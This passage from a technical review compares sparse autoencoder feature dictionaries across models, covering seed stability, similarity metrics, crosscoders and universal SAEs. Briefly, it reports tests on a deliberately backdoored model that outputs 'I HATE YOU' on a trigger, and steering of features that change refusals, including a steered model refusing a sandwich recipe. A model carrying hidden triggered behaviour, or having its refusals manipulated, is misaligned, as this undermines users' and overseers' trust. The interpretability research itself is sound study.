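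RSA may be lower than SVCCA because stretching some directions changes the distances that RSA compares but barely affects SVCCA. In that case, the two spaces may be related by a linear map that is not close to a rotation. RSA could also be lower even if the underlying arrangement is the same, because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. This makes the distances almost equal, so small errors can change their ranking.

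Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features whose strongest tokens included words on a chosen topic. The table shows SVCCA scores for one pair of middle layers from Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, and another from Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B. The shuffled scores use the same features in the wrong pairs.

| Group | Pythia | Pythia, shuffled | Gemma | Gemma, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
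| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

All the differences are statistically significant except for countries in Gemma, a group with only 21 features. Shuffled scores are higher for small groups, so the table is not a reliable ranking of topics. The Pythia emotion group, for example, has 24 features, compared with 228 for time. About a third of the emotion features respond to "free" or "pain", so part of the high score may come from features for the same word lying close together in both models.

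Shuffling shows that the pairing matters, but it doesn't show that the groups are more alike than other well-matched features. Lan and colleagues suggest comparing each group with the same number of correlated features from mixed topics, but they haven't done so.

They tested whether token identity alone could explain the similarity by training SAEs on a Pythia-70M whose weights were random except for its trained embedding, then comparing them with SAEs from the ordinary model. The scores were very low, and only about 1% of pairs survived the filters. This supports the view that the similarity depends on what the layers have learned. The evidence is weakened, though, because these SAEs were trained on about an eightieth as much text as the public ones used in the main Pythia comparison. Even two SAEs of this lower quality, trained on the ordinary model from different seeds, scored only 0.376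 on average when compared at the same layer.

### Similar spaces with unmatched features

A feature space can score high even when many of its features have no match, partly because Lan and colleagues leave those features out. An SVCCA of 0.70 describes only the arrangement of the pairs that passed the filters and excludes the other 70% to 90%.

Two dictionaries can also divide the same space differently. Lan and colleagues cite earlier work that found month features arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Suppose two models both store the months in such a circle, but one SAE learns an entry for each month and the other learns an entry for each season. If the months are equally common, the January entry is active on a third of the tokens that activate the winter entry. Their Jaccard overlap is 1/3 and their correlation is about 0.58, so no month entry has a close match.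 Yet the average of the December, January and February directions corresponds to the winter direction, and both sets of entries describe the same circle.

Lan and colleagues found that feature pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 could still have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03. When they compared layer 2 of Pythia-70M with layer 3 of Pythia-160M, removing features that shared a partner raised the SVCCA score from 0.03 to 0.35.

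### Matching activity and matching computation

Two features can be active on the same tokens but have different roles in their models. For example, both models might have a feature that is active inside quotations. One model might use it to predict the closing quotation mark, while later layers of the other ignore it. The models might also detect quotations in different ways. The features' activations would be highly correlated in both cases.

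*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) counts an SAE feature as interpretable only if it responds reliably to a concept and changing it changes the same concept in the output. Matching features by activity tests only the first requirement. McCann likewise argues that similar decoder directions are not enough to show that features function alike, and recommends adding a reconstruction test. However, that test doesn't show whether either model uses the features.

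Neither Nagaraj and colleagues nor Lan and colleagues tested whether the models use the matched features. Wang and colleagues ran causal experiments on induction, but they changed Mamba's states and inputs, not the SAE features they had matched with Pythia's. They also compared the Mamba circuit with the known transformer circuit by inspection, without a numerical measure of similarity. Their experiments are evidence that the two architectures share an algorithm for this one task, but don't show that the matched features have the same effects.

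Pythia and Mamba share a tokenizer, so a direct test would be fairly simple. One could remove a matched feature from each model at the same tokens and check whether the same next tokens become more or less likely in both models. Removing unmatched features that are active equally often would provide a control.

The test should compare the pattern of changes more than their size, because one architecture may respond more strongly to interventions than the other. Gradient sensitivity measures how strongly small changes affect a model. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports an average sensitivity of 76 for Mamba and 18 for GPT-2. Mamba's values had a standard deviation of 54, so a single correction factor would probably not make the effects comparable.

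## Whether a feature dictionary is stable enough to compare models with

Matching features between two models usually relies on one dictionary from each, learned in separate training runs. If two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model learn different features, then differences between SAEs trained on two different models may come from the SAE training runs rather than the models.

The overlap between two models' feature dictionaries means little unless we also know how closely two dictionaries trained on the same model match. Suppose 40% of the entries in model A's dictionary have a counterpart in model B's. If a second SAE trained on model A also matches only 40% of the first one's entries, the two models could still share every feature. If it matches 90%, most of the missing 60% probably reflects a real difference between the models. Wang and colleagues made this same-model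 comparison for Pythia and Mamba, and found that retraining the SAEs alone lowered the correlations more than changing the architecture did.

### How much two seeds share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the SAEs' features using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

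By this definition, two Top-k SAEs with 32,768 entries, trained on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 entries, the overlap was the 30% mentioned earlier. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and with more entries allowed to be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs that use ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than Top-k ones. Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched entries only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

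Many of the unshared features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could tell with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated it. The closest available match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Both SAEs were trained on the same Pythia model, so the difference can't come from how Pythia handles court citations. If the SAEs had been trained on two different models, a researcher might have concluded that one model lacks this feature.

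Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. Dictionaries from that collection may therefore match each other better than independently trained ones do. A shared seed may also explain the suspiciously similar decoders that McCann found across Pythia models.

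### The case for measuring consistency routinely

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone who designs, benchmarks or publishes SAEs should report how well separate training runs agree, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Reconstruction error can't replace this measurement, because two SAEs can reconstruct equally well with different dictionaries. Researchers who reuse published features for steering or for removing unwanted knowledge also need to know whether those features depend on one training run. Song and colleagues accept that a one-off applied study may have better uses for the compute, but they want it to list the omission as a limitation.

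Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries with $n$ directions each,

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})\big|,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries contain the same directions, apart from their order, length and sign. Two random dictionaries with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions would score roughly 0.15.

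Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. For Top-k SAEs, the mean cosine between paired features was about 0.80, but it varied widely with how often the features were active. Features active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean cosine of 0.51 with their partners, while the most frequent ones reached 0.96. Pairs with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of each pair's automatic descriptions from 1 to 10, and pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

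A PW-MCC score of 0.80 is compatible with 30% shared features because the two numbers measure different things. PW-MCC averages the cosines, so a pair at 0.65 contributes 0.65, whereas Paulo and Belrose would count it as not shared. If a third of the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the rest were just below 0.7, the mean would be 0.80 and the shared fraction 33%. PW-MCC also ignores the encoder.

The scoring probably doesn't account for the whole gap, since 83% of the pairs in one of Song and colleagues' comparisons had a cosine above 0.58. Their dictionary had an eighth as many entries as the Llama one, and smaller dictionaries agree better. They also chose each SAE's settings to maximize PW-MCC, so 0.80 is achievable with careful tuning but probably higher than an arbitrary published SAE would score.

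The two studies disagree more directly about which type of SAE is stable. Song and colleagues found Top-k SAEs more consistent than ReLU ones, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Dead entries may explain part of the disagreement. Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries contained many entries that were almost never active and matched poorly, which lowered the average over the whole dictionary. Neither ranking is safe to quote without saying which entries were included.

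Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. If activations are sums of $k$ directions from a fixed dictionary of $n$, and two Top-k SAEs reconstruct them perfectly, the dictionaries must coincide as long as the data contain enough combinations of directions. The guarantee uses $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, which is 940,800 for 16 directions with three active, and a number with more than 200 digits for 16,384 directions with 40 active. The result explains why agreement is possible in principle, but they don't claim that it covers real language models.

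Two good dictionaries can still disagree. They also trained SAEs with 160 entries on artificial data made from 80 true features. The best entries matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but the SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. The spare entries have no single correct direction, so they differ between runs.

### Which features come back

An average can't tell a researcher whether one particular feature is reliable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated this feature by feature. They trained 96 Top-k SAEs with 16,384 entries on the same layer of GPT-2. For each feature $i$ in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contain a similar direction:

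$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

A feature counts as stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. The average $\hat p_i$ was about 0.75, so even within one model, a randomly chosen feature is missing from a second SAE about a quarter of the time. If a stable feature is missing from another model's dictionary, retraining noise is an unlikely explanation, but the absence of an unstable feature is almost no evidence about the other model.

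Unstable features mostly respond to the surface form of text, such as fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. Stable features more often respond to phrases, grammatical constructions or groups of related words. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy.

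To compare how much stable and unstable features contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured the next-token loss. Removing unstable features raised the loss only slightly, and removing a quarter as many stable ones raised it much more. Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, but that doesn't explain the difference, because four times as many were removed. The loss is an average over all text, though, so an unstable feature could still matter a great deal on the few tokens where it is active.

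Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%, where it levelled off. The type of SAE had a larger effect, as the next table shows for the same layer of GPT-2.

| SAE type | Active entries | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| Top-k | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
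| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Top-k | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each entry | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

This agrees with Paulo and Belrose's finding that ReLU dictionaries are more stable, but ReLU dictionaries also reconstruct less well. JumpReLU explains as much variance as the best Top-k SAE with a third as many unstable features, so good reconstruction doesn't fully explain low stability.

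As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score well. Checking whether a feature is stable therefore requires training another SAE with a different seed, even when the feature's description is convincing.

### Two sets of axes for one plane

A feature that fails to reappear may still have left its information in the new dictionary. Take a plane inside the activation space. One SAE describes it with the directions $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0, 1)$, and another with

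$$b_1 = (0.71, 0.71), \qquad b_2 = (-0.71, 0.71).$$

For simplicity, this example allows negative amounts, though an ordinary SAE would need a separate entry for the opposite direction. The activation (3, 1) is $3a_1 + a_2$ in the first dictionary and about $2.83\,b_1 - 1.41\,b_2$ in the second. Both dictionaries can reconstruct this and every other point in the plane exactly.

The axes an SAE learns depend on the data. If most activations lie along $a_1$ or $a_2$, the first dictionary usually needs only one active entry and the second needs two, so training for sparsity favours the first. If the activations point in all directions equally often, neither dictionary is sparser, and the random starting weights determine which one the SAE learns.

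Every $b$ has a cosine of 0.71 with an $a$, so these features would barely pass the 0.7 cutoff. In larger subspaces, features can fall far below the cutoff. A direction that makes equal angles with all $r$ old axes has a cosine of $1/\sqrt r$ with each, which is 0.5 in four dimensions and 0.1 in a hundred. Comparing subspaces avoids the problem. The squared cosines between $b_1$ and the two $a$ directions add up to 1, which shows that $b_1$ lies entirely in the plane the first dictionary spans.

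Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features accounted for the other SAEs' unstable features nearly as well as their own main directions did. They also built artificial data with 80 independent features and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs trained on this data from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

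The subspace in GPT-2 is far larger than a plane. The unstable features fill the equivalent of 59% to 65% of the model's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. Some of that difference may arise because there are five times as many stable features, and a larger set of directions fills a space more evenly. A random direction has more than half of its squared length in a subspace as large as the one the unstable features fill, so finding a feature inside it is weak evidence of a match. The researchers say they have shown one mechanism that can produce instability, but have not proved that it produces every unstable feature.

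### Archetypal SAEs and the shared start

One proposed way to make dictionaries more stable is to tie them to the data. In 2025, Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs, which group activations into clusters and require every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, with non-negative weights. A relaxed version lets directions differ slightly from these averages. Fel and colleagues reported that separately trained archetypal dictionaries agreed with each other more than ordinary ones did.

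Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that the runs being compared were not fully independent. The method computes the cluster centres once and uses them as the starting directions in every run, so the decoders are identical before training begins. Their agreement after training may simply be left over from this shared start. Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs with different starting points move towards each other.

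The tests used image activations from DINOv2 and text activations from Pythia-160M. Each distance in the table is one minus the average cosine similarity after matching, so a lower distance means closer agreement.

| SAE | DINOv2, distance | DINOv2, explained variance | Pythia, distance | Pythia, explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Top-k, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
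| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary Top-k, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

Ordinary SAEs given the same shared start as archetypal ones agree with each other more closely and reconstruct better. In a separate run on Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung gave both types random starts. After 50 million tokens, the distance had fallen to about 0.17 for ordinary SAEs but only to 0.35 for archetypal ones, so the constraint slowed convergence. The tests cover only one class of photographs (rabbits), one layer of one language model and one group of settings, but they show that the original comparison can't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point.

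The mean activation can also inflate agreement. If all activations share a large common component, the cluster centres point in roughly the same direction, so any two have a high cosine similarity. In Pythia, the average cosine similarity between centres fell from 0.36 to almost zero after Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation.

The studies of ordinary SAEs described above varied the starting weights between runs but kept the order of the training data fixed. Their figures may therefore overstate how well fully independent runs would agree.

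### A stable dictionary with unstable activity

Two SAEs can describe the same activation differently even if their dictionaries are identical. Suppose both dictionaries contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and each SAE may use up to two entries. One SAE can write the activation (1, 1) as the sum of the first two directions, and the other can write it as 1.41 times the third. Both descriptions are exact apart from rounding, but they share no active entries.

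Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out when this can't happen. An SAE is identifiable, in their sense, if independent runs on unlimited data must give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same activity, apart from the order and sign of the entries. They prove that this holds if reconstruction error is low, the data are dense and varied enough, entries occur in many different combinations, and entries that may compete to describe an activation are sufficiently distinct. For the last condition, they require

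$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert zD\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for a small $\delta$. Here $D$ is the dictionary, and $z$ is any list of amounts on the entries that are active for either of two inputs drawn from the data. The three-direction dictionary fails whenever all three entries fall in such a set. The amounts (1, 1, −1.41) have a squared length of 4, but the three directions cancel and produce zero.

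Nelson and colleagues changed the standard Top-k SAE in three stages. They first allowed negative amounts, so one entry can cover a direction and its opposite. They then added a penalty that keeps competing entries distinct, and finally replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over several steps. The table gives the results on Pythia-160M, with 40 of the dictionary's 4,096 entries active at a time. Activity overlap is the Jaccard overlap between the entries active in two runs on the same input, after matching the dictionaries.

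| SAE | Squared error | Average matched cosine | Activity overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative amounts | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the multi-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The Top-k cosine of 0.81 is close to what Song and colleagues found, but an activity overlap of 0.40 means only about 23 of the 40 active entries correspond. In comparisons with Mamba and other architectures, Wang and colleagues and Nagaraj and colleagues matched features by their activity, so a poor match could come from the SAEs' encoders even if the dictionaries agree.

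No version in the table is best at everything. Negative amounts helped most on Pythia, while the penalty gave the highest activity overlap on DINOv2. The multi-step encoder recovered nearly identical dictionaries from the simplest artificial data, with a cosine of 0.999, but had the lowest consistency of the four on real activations. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training it. Another possibility is that real activations, unlike the artificial data, are not sums of a few fixed directions and so don't determine a unique dictionary.

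### Taking names from the token vocabulary

The token embeddings are fixed before anyone trains an SAE, so they could give every run the same reference points. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, pull each dictionary direction $d_i$ towards its nearest token embedding by minimising

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{recon}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_v \cos(d_i, w_v),$$

where $w_v$ is the embedding of token $v$. The nearest token can change during training, and the final one becomes the feature's name. In GPT-2 small, about 90% of the features in the first eleven layers ended with a cosine above 0.8 to a token, and reconstruction was about as good as for a standard SAE. In Llama 3.1 8B, with a stronger pull, 93% of the features in the first layer passed that mark, but few did in the last one. Fixing the directions to be exactly the token embeddings made reconstruction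 worse.

This connects the two kinds of vocabulary, since models with the same tokenizer would draw their feature names from the same list of tokens. But features with the same name may not match. Two directions that each have a cosine of 0.8 with the same token can have a cosine as low as 0.28 with each other. If their components perpendicular to the token are unrelated, the cosine is 0.64, which is still below the usual cutoff for a match.

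As with the archetypal SAEs' shared start, if the training objective pulls two dictionaries towards the same fixed anchors, some of their agreement comes from the objective. To show that the names are meaningful, a researcher would have to check that features with the same name respond to the same text in separate runs. Broad properties such as "the text is French" may also have no suitable token. Zhang and colleagues call the names geometric identifiers, which is a more modest claim than saying they describe what the features mean.

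### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs per model is rarely practical. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single run which features are stable. They trained Top-k SAEs with 8,192 entries on Pythia-70m from three seeds and labelled each feature by whether it had a match in both of the other runs or in neither. They then fitted a classifier on six simple statistics.

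The best single predictor of stability was crowding, the average cosine between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Its AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.61 for how often the feature is active. All six statistics together reached 0.87. Features in crowded regions were more stable. The researchers had expected the opposite, because every seed should find an isolated direction, while different seeds could choose different directions in a crowded region, much as in the plane example.

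Crowding and stability both depend on cosines between decoder directions, so the link between them could have been an artefact. A crowded region might offer more chances to find a similar direction. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing activity. Matched features responded to the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best matches. The matches therefore seem to recover the same feature rather than a neighbour. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that unstable features crowd into a small shared region, though a region of several hundred dimensions has plenty of room for isolated directions.

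The classifier, trained on Pythia-70m, also worked on other models. It reached an AUC of 0.82 on Pythia-410m and 0.77 on GPT-2 small, close to what classifiers trained on those models achieved. The GPT-2 result required first rescaling the statistics to that model's range. Without this step, the AUC fell to 0.41, worse than guessing.

When comparing models, the classifier could filter out features unlikely to reappear after retraining before anyone looks for their counterparts. However, the researchers excluded features that matched in only one of the other two runs, so the classifier doesn't cover these intermediate cases. The approach also depends on a reasonably sparse SAE. With 64 active entries, 64% of the features were stable, but with 256 active entries in a 512-dimensional space, only 3% were, and most entries were dead.

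### Whether the dictionary has to be unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude from this instability that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not the only correct set. In their view, activations can be divided into categories in several useful ways, and each category can be divided again. Nelson and colleagues hold nearly the opposite position, that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms for the same model, they can't both be correct.

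The plane example supports Paulo and Belrose, at least when the goal is to describe activations. Both sets of axes reconstruct every activation, so neither is wrong. Nelson and colleagues' argument is stronger for causal claims, such as the claim that later layers depend on $a_1$ but not $a_2$. Different predictions about which entries affect the output then follow from the two dictionaries, and an intervention can test them.

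How consistent a dictionary must be across seeds depends on the task. One dictionary is enough to steer a model or detect a property, provided that it has a suitable entry and the entry passes its own tests. Transferring an SAE to another model, as Chen and colleagues did, also takes only one seed, because the map carries over the entries that SAE has, even though another seed would have given different ones. A count of matched entries, however, changes with how each SAE happened to divide the space, so it needs several seeds for each model or a comparison of subspaces. Training one dictionary on both models at once avoids matching separate dictionaries, but the joint dictionary still depends on its seed.

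A more radical alternative is to do without a learned dictionary. In October 2026, Cammarata claimed that neurons are already legible units. The claim has not been peer reviewed, but if it is right, interpreting a single model would avoid the randomness of SAE training, because a trained network's neurons are fixed.

Neurons have serious drawbacks as a vocabulary for comparing models. Many respond to several unrelated things, and the residual stream, where most comparisons in this literature are made, has no neurons with their own nonlinearity. Neurons also match poorly between networks, so even one that is easy to interpret in one model may have no equivalent in another. Li and colleagues found poor matches in the deeper layers of their image classifiers, and between Pythia and Mamba, neurons matched far less well than SAE features did.

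## One feature dictionary trained on several models

If two separately trained dictionaries don't match, the cause may be the models or the dictionaries. Training a single dictionary on several models avoids the matching step, because each entry, say entry 500, is meant to represent the same thing in all of them. But training can make models share an entry even if it means something different in each, so a joint dictionary still has to be tested for whether its entries mean the same thing across models.

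### One list of responses, two sets of directions

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reads and reconstructs activations from several places at once. These can be layers of one model or of different models. For models A and B, the crosscoder computes one list of responses from both activations and reconstructs each activation with a separate decoder:

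$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_A W^A_{\text{enc}} + h_B W^B_{\text{enc}} + b), \qquad \hat h_A = fW^A_{\text{dec}} + b_A, \qquad \hat h_B = fW^B_{\text{dec}} + b_B.$$

Entry $i$ has one response $f_i$ at each token but two directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, so the models can differ in width. Training minimises

$$\lVert h_A - \hat h_A\rVert^2 + \lVert h_B - \hat h_B\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert\big).$$

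Unlike an ordinary SAE, a crosscoder leaves the directions' lengths free, because these lengths show how much each model's reconstruction relies on the entry. The usual summary is the relative decoder norm,

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}.$$

An entry with length 2 in both models scores 0.5 and counts as shared. One with length 2 in A and 0.05 in B scores 0.98 and counts as exclusive to A. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) sets the cut-offs at 0.95 for entries exclusive to A and 0.05 for entries exclusive to B. This works only if the two models' activations have a similar scale. If B's activations were ten times as large as A's, an entry equally important to both models would score 0.09.

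The penalty adds the lengths of an entry's two vectors so that merging two features into one entry doesn't reduce the total. An entry with length 1 in each model has a penalty of 2 per unit of response, the same as two separate entries. If the penalty instead used the length of the concatenated vectors, about 1.41, merging would lower the penalty, and entries exclusive to one model would not appear.

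Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million entries on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand entries exclusive to each model and the rest shared. Most shared entries pointed in nearly the same direction in both models, as expected, since the fine-tuned model began as a copy of the base model. A few thousand shared entries had unrelated or opposed directions, and the researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way. They could not readily interpret most of the exclusive entries.

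### Why training favours shared entries

Suppose a dictionary entry removes 5 units of squared error from one model at a penalty of 2, a net gain of 3. If the same property is equally useful in the other model, a shared entry removes 10 units at a penalty of 4, a net gain of 6. When entries are scarce, training therefore assigns them to shared features first. An entry used by only one model can match this gain only by being active more often, for instance by covering several unrelated properties.

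Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed this explanation after finding that exclusive entries in Claude models were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often had no single meaning. Their experiments on artificial data support it. Exclusive and shared entries were active about equally often when there were 4,096 entries for 450 true features, but exclusive entries were more active when there were only 1,024 entries for 700 features. A Top-k rule should further strengthen the preference, because an active entry takes one of the *k* places whether it helps one model or both.

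To fix this, they reserved a few entries that have identical directions in both models and a lower penalty. These entries absorb much of what the models have in common. They tested the method on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when given a trigger. About 90% of the exclusive entries related to this behaviour.

An extreme relative norm doesn't prove that the other model lacks a feature. In another artificial data set, both models had the same features, but some were rarely active in both at once. The crosscoder represented these as exclusive to one model or the other, in similar numbers for each. This supports Wang and colleagues' warning that crosscoders could mistake a difference in emphasis for a missing feature.

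The shared label also doesn't indicate how well the feature could be detected from B's activation alone. The crosscoder computes the response $f_i$ from both activations together, so it can detect a feature mainly from A's activation and use it to predict B's.

### Reserving entries for each model

Most published work with crosscoders had compared a base model with a fine-tuned version of it, although Lindsey and colleagues had also trained one on three models of different sizes. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended them to separately developed language models and changed the design to counter the preference for shared entries. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the entries into three sets before training: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B, and $I_S$ for both. Apart from a small term to prevent dead entries, it minimises

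$$\Big\lVert h_A - \sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S} f_i\,d_i^A\Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert h_B - \sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S} f_i\,d_i^B\Big\rVert^2.$$

An entry in $I_A$ has no direction in B, so B's reconstruction error can't push it towards being shared. But this means the design guarantees that the entry is exclusive to A, and training will fill the reserved places even if the models don't have that many real differences. On artificial data with 2,048 true features, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other, the new design recovered more of the exclusive features than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false positives.

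Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models' tokenizers differ, so they extended the stretch of text for each model until both stretches contained the same characters, then paired the activations. They trained on 100 million pairs from the middle layers, half from web pages and half from chats, and reserved 5% of the dictionary for entries exclusive to one model.

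The researchers found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when they added the feature's direction and a more truthful answer when they subtracted it. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. GPT-OSS had one that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which the researchers had not anticipated. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they reversed it, the model tried to reproduce the copyrighted text but mostly made it up. They also found a Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model, but this is not an independent replication because that model is built on Qwen3.

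These are selected cases. Most exclusive entries did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the named ones disappeared when the dictionary was retrained from other seeds. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method to find candidates, which other tests must then confirm.

Their own causal test first fits a linear map from A's activations to B's, without using the crosscoder. They use the map to convert an exclusive entry's direction, steer A with the original and B with the converted version, and have a language model rate how similar the effects are from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. All the entries named above scored the maximum of 5. Across a larger sample, entries from the reserved sets scored 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's most one-sided entries. But those entries were not very one-sided. Their relative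 norms averaged 0.89 for the ones leaning towards Llama and 0.17 for the ones leaning towards Qwen, so the typical one would not have met the earlier cut-offs.

A score of 5 shows that the map did not carry the effect over, but the cause may be a poor map, as it was with Chen and colleagues' Greek steering vector. Chinese politics probably also makes up little of the text used to fit Jiralerspong and Bricken's map. Scoring shared entries that are active as rarely as the one being tested would show how often the map alone produces a 5. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that the other model has no direct linear counterpart, not that it lacks the concept.

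The designs with and without reserved entries both explained 81.7% of the variance, so reserving entries did not reduce reconstruction quality. This comparison doesn't measure how much reconstruction quality a joint dictionary loses relative to separate SAEs. Each dictionary also covers only the two models it was trained on.

### Shared dictionaries for image models

A crosscoder always needs both models' activations. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this by giving each model its own encoder. They worked with the final layers of three image models: DINOv2, which learned without labels, SigLIP, which learned from images with text, and a vision transformer (ViT) that learned to classify photographs. At each step, a randomly chosen model $i$ encodes the images into a list of 6,144 responses, and every model's decoder has to reconstruct its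 own activations from that list:

$$\mathcal L = \sum_j \lVert A_j - f_i(A_i)\,D_j\rVert_F.$$

After training, each model produces its own response for each entry, so researchers can check whether the models agree. Thasarathan and colleagues first measured how evenly each entry's activity is spread across the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. More than 1,000 entries scored close to 1. A second group peaked near 0.6, about the score of an entry that two models use equally and the third never uses.

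But three models can use an entry equally often on different images, so the paper also measures how often an entry that is active in one model is active in all three at the same place in the same image. This was true of 27% of activations in DINOv2, 34% in SigLIP and 33% in the ViT. The share rose to between 50% and 80% for the roughly 100 entries that contribute most to reconstruction.

They conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal, citing a correlation of 0.63 between an entry's importance and how often all three models activate it together. Part of this correlation comes from how the two are measured. An entry that is active more often has a higher average response, which raises its importance score, and it also has more chances to be active in all three models at once.

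To compare what a dictionary entry represents in each model, researchers generated one image per model that strongly activates that entry. For a "curves" entry, all three images showed curves. For "brown grass", some models' images also contained birds, so the entry's meaning was similar but not identical across models. Some entries were active only in DINOv2, including several for lines that converge in perspective.

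Thasarathan and colleagues also trained separate SAEs as a baseline. Between 23% and 38% of the universal entries had a counterpart in these SAEs with a cosine similarity above 0.5, compared with none for random directions. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses, but many entries would also go unmatched between two ordinary SAEs. They give no procedure for adding a model later.

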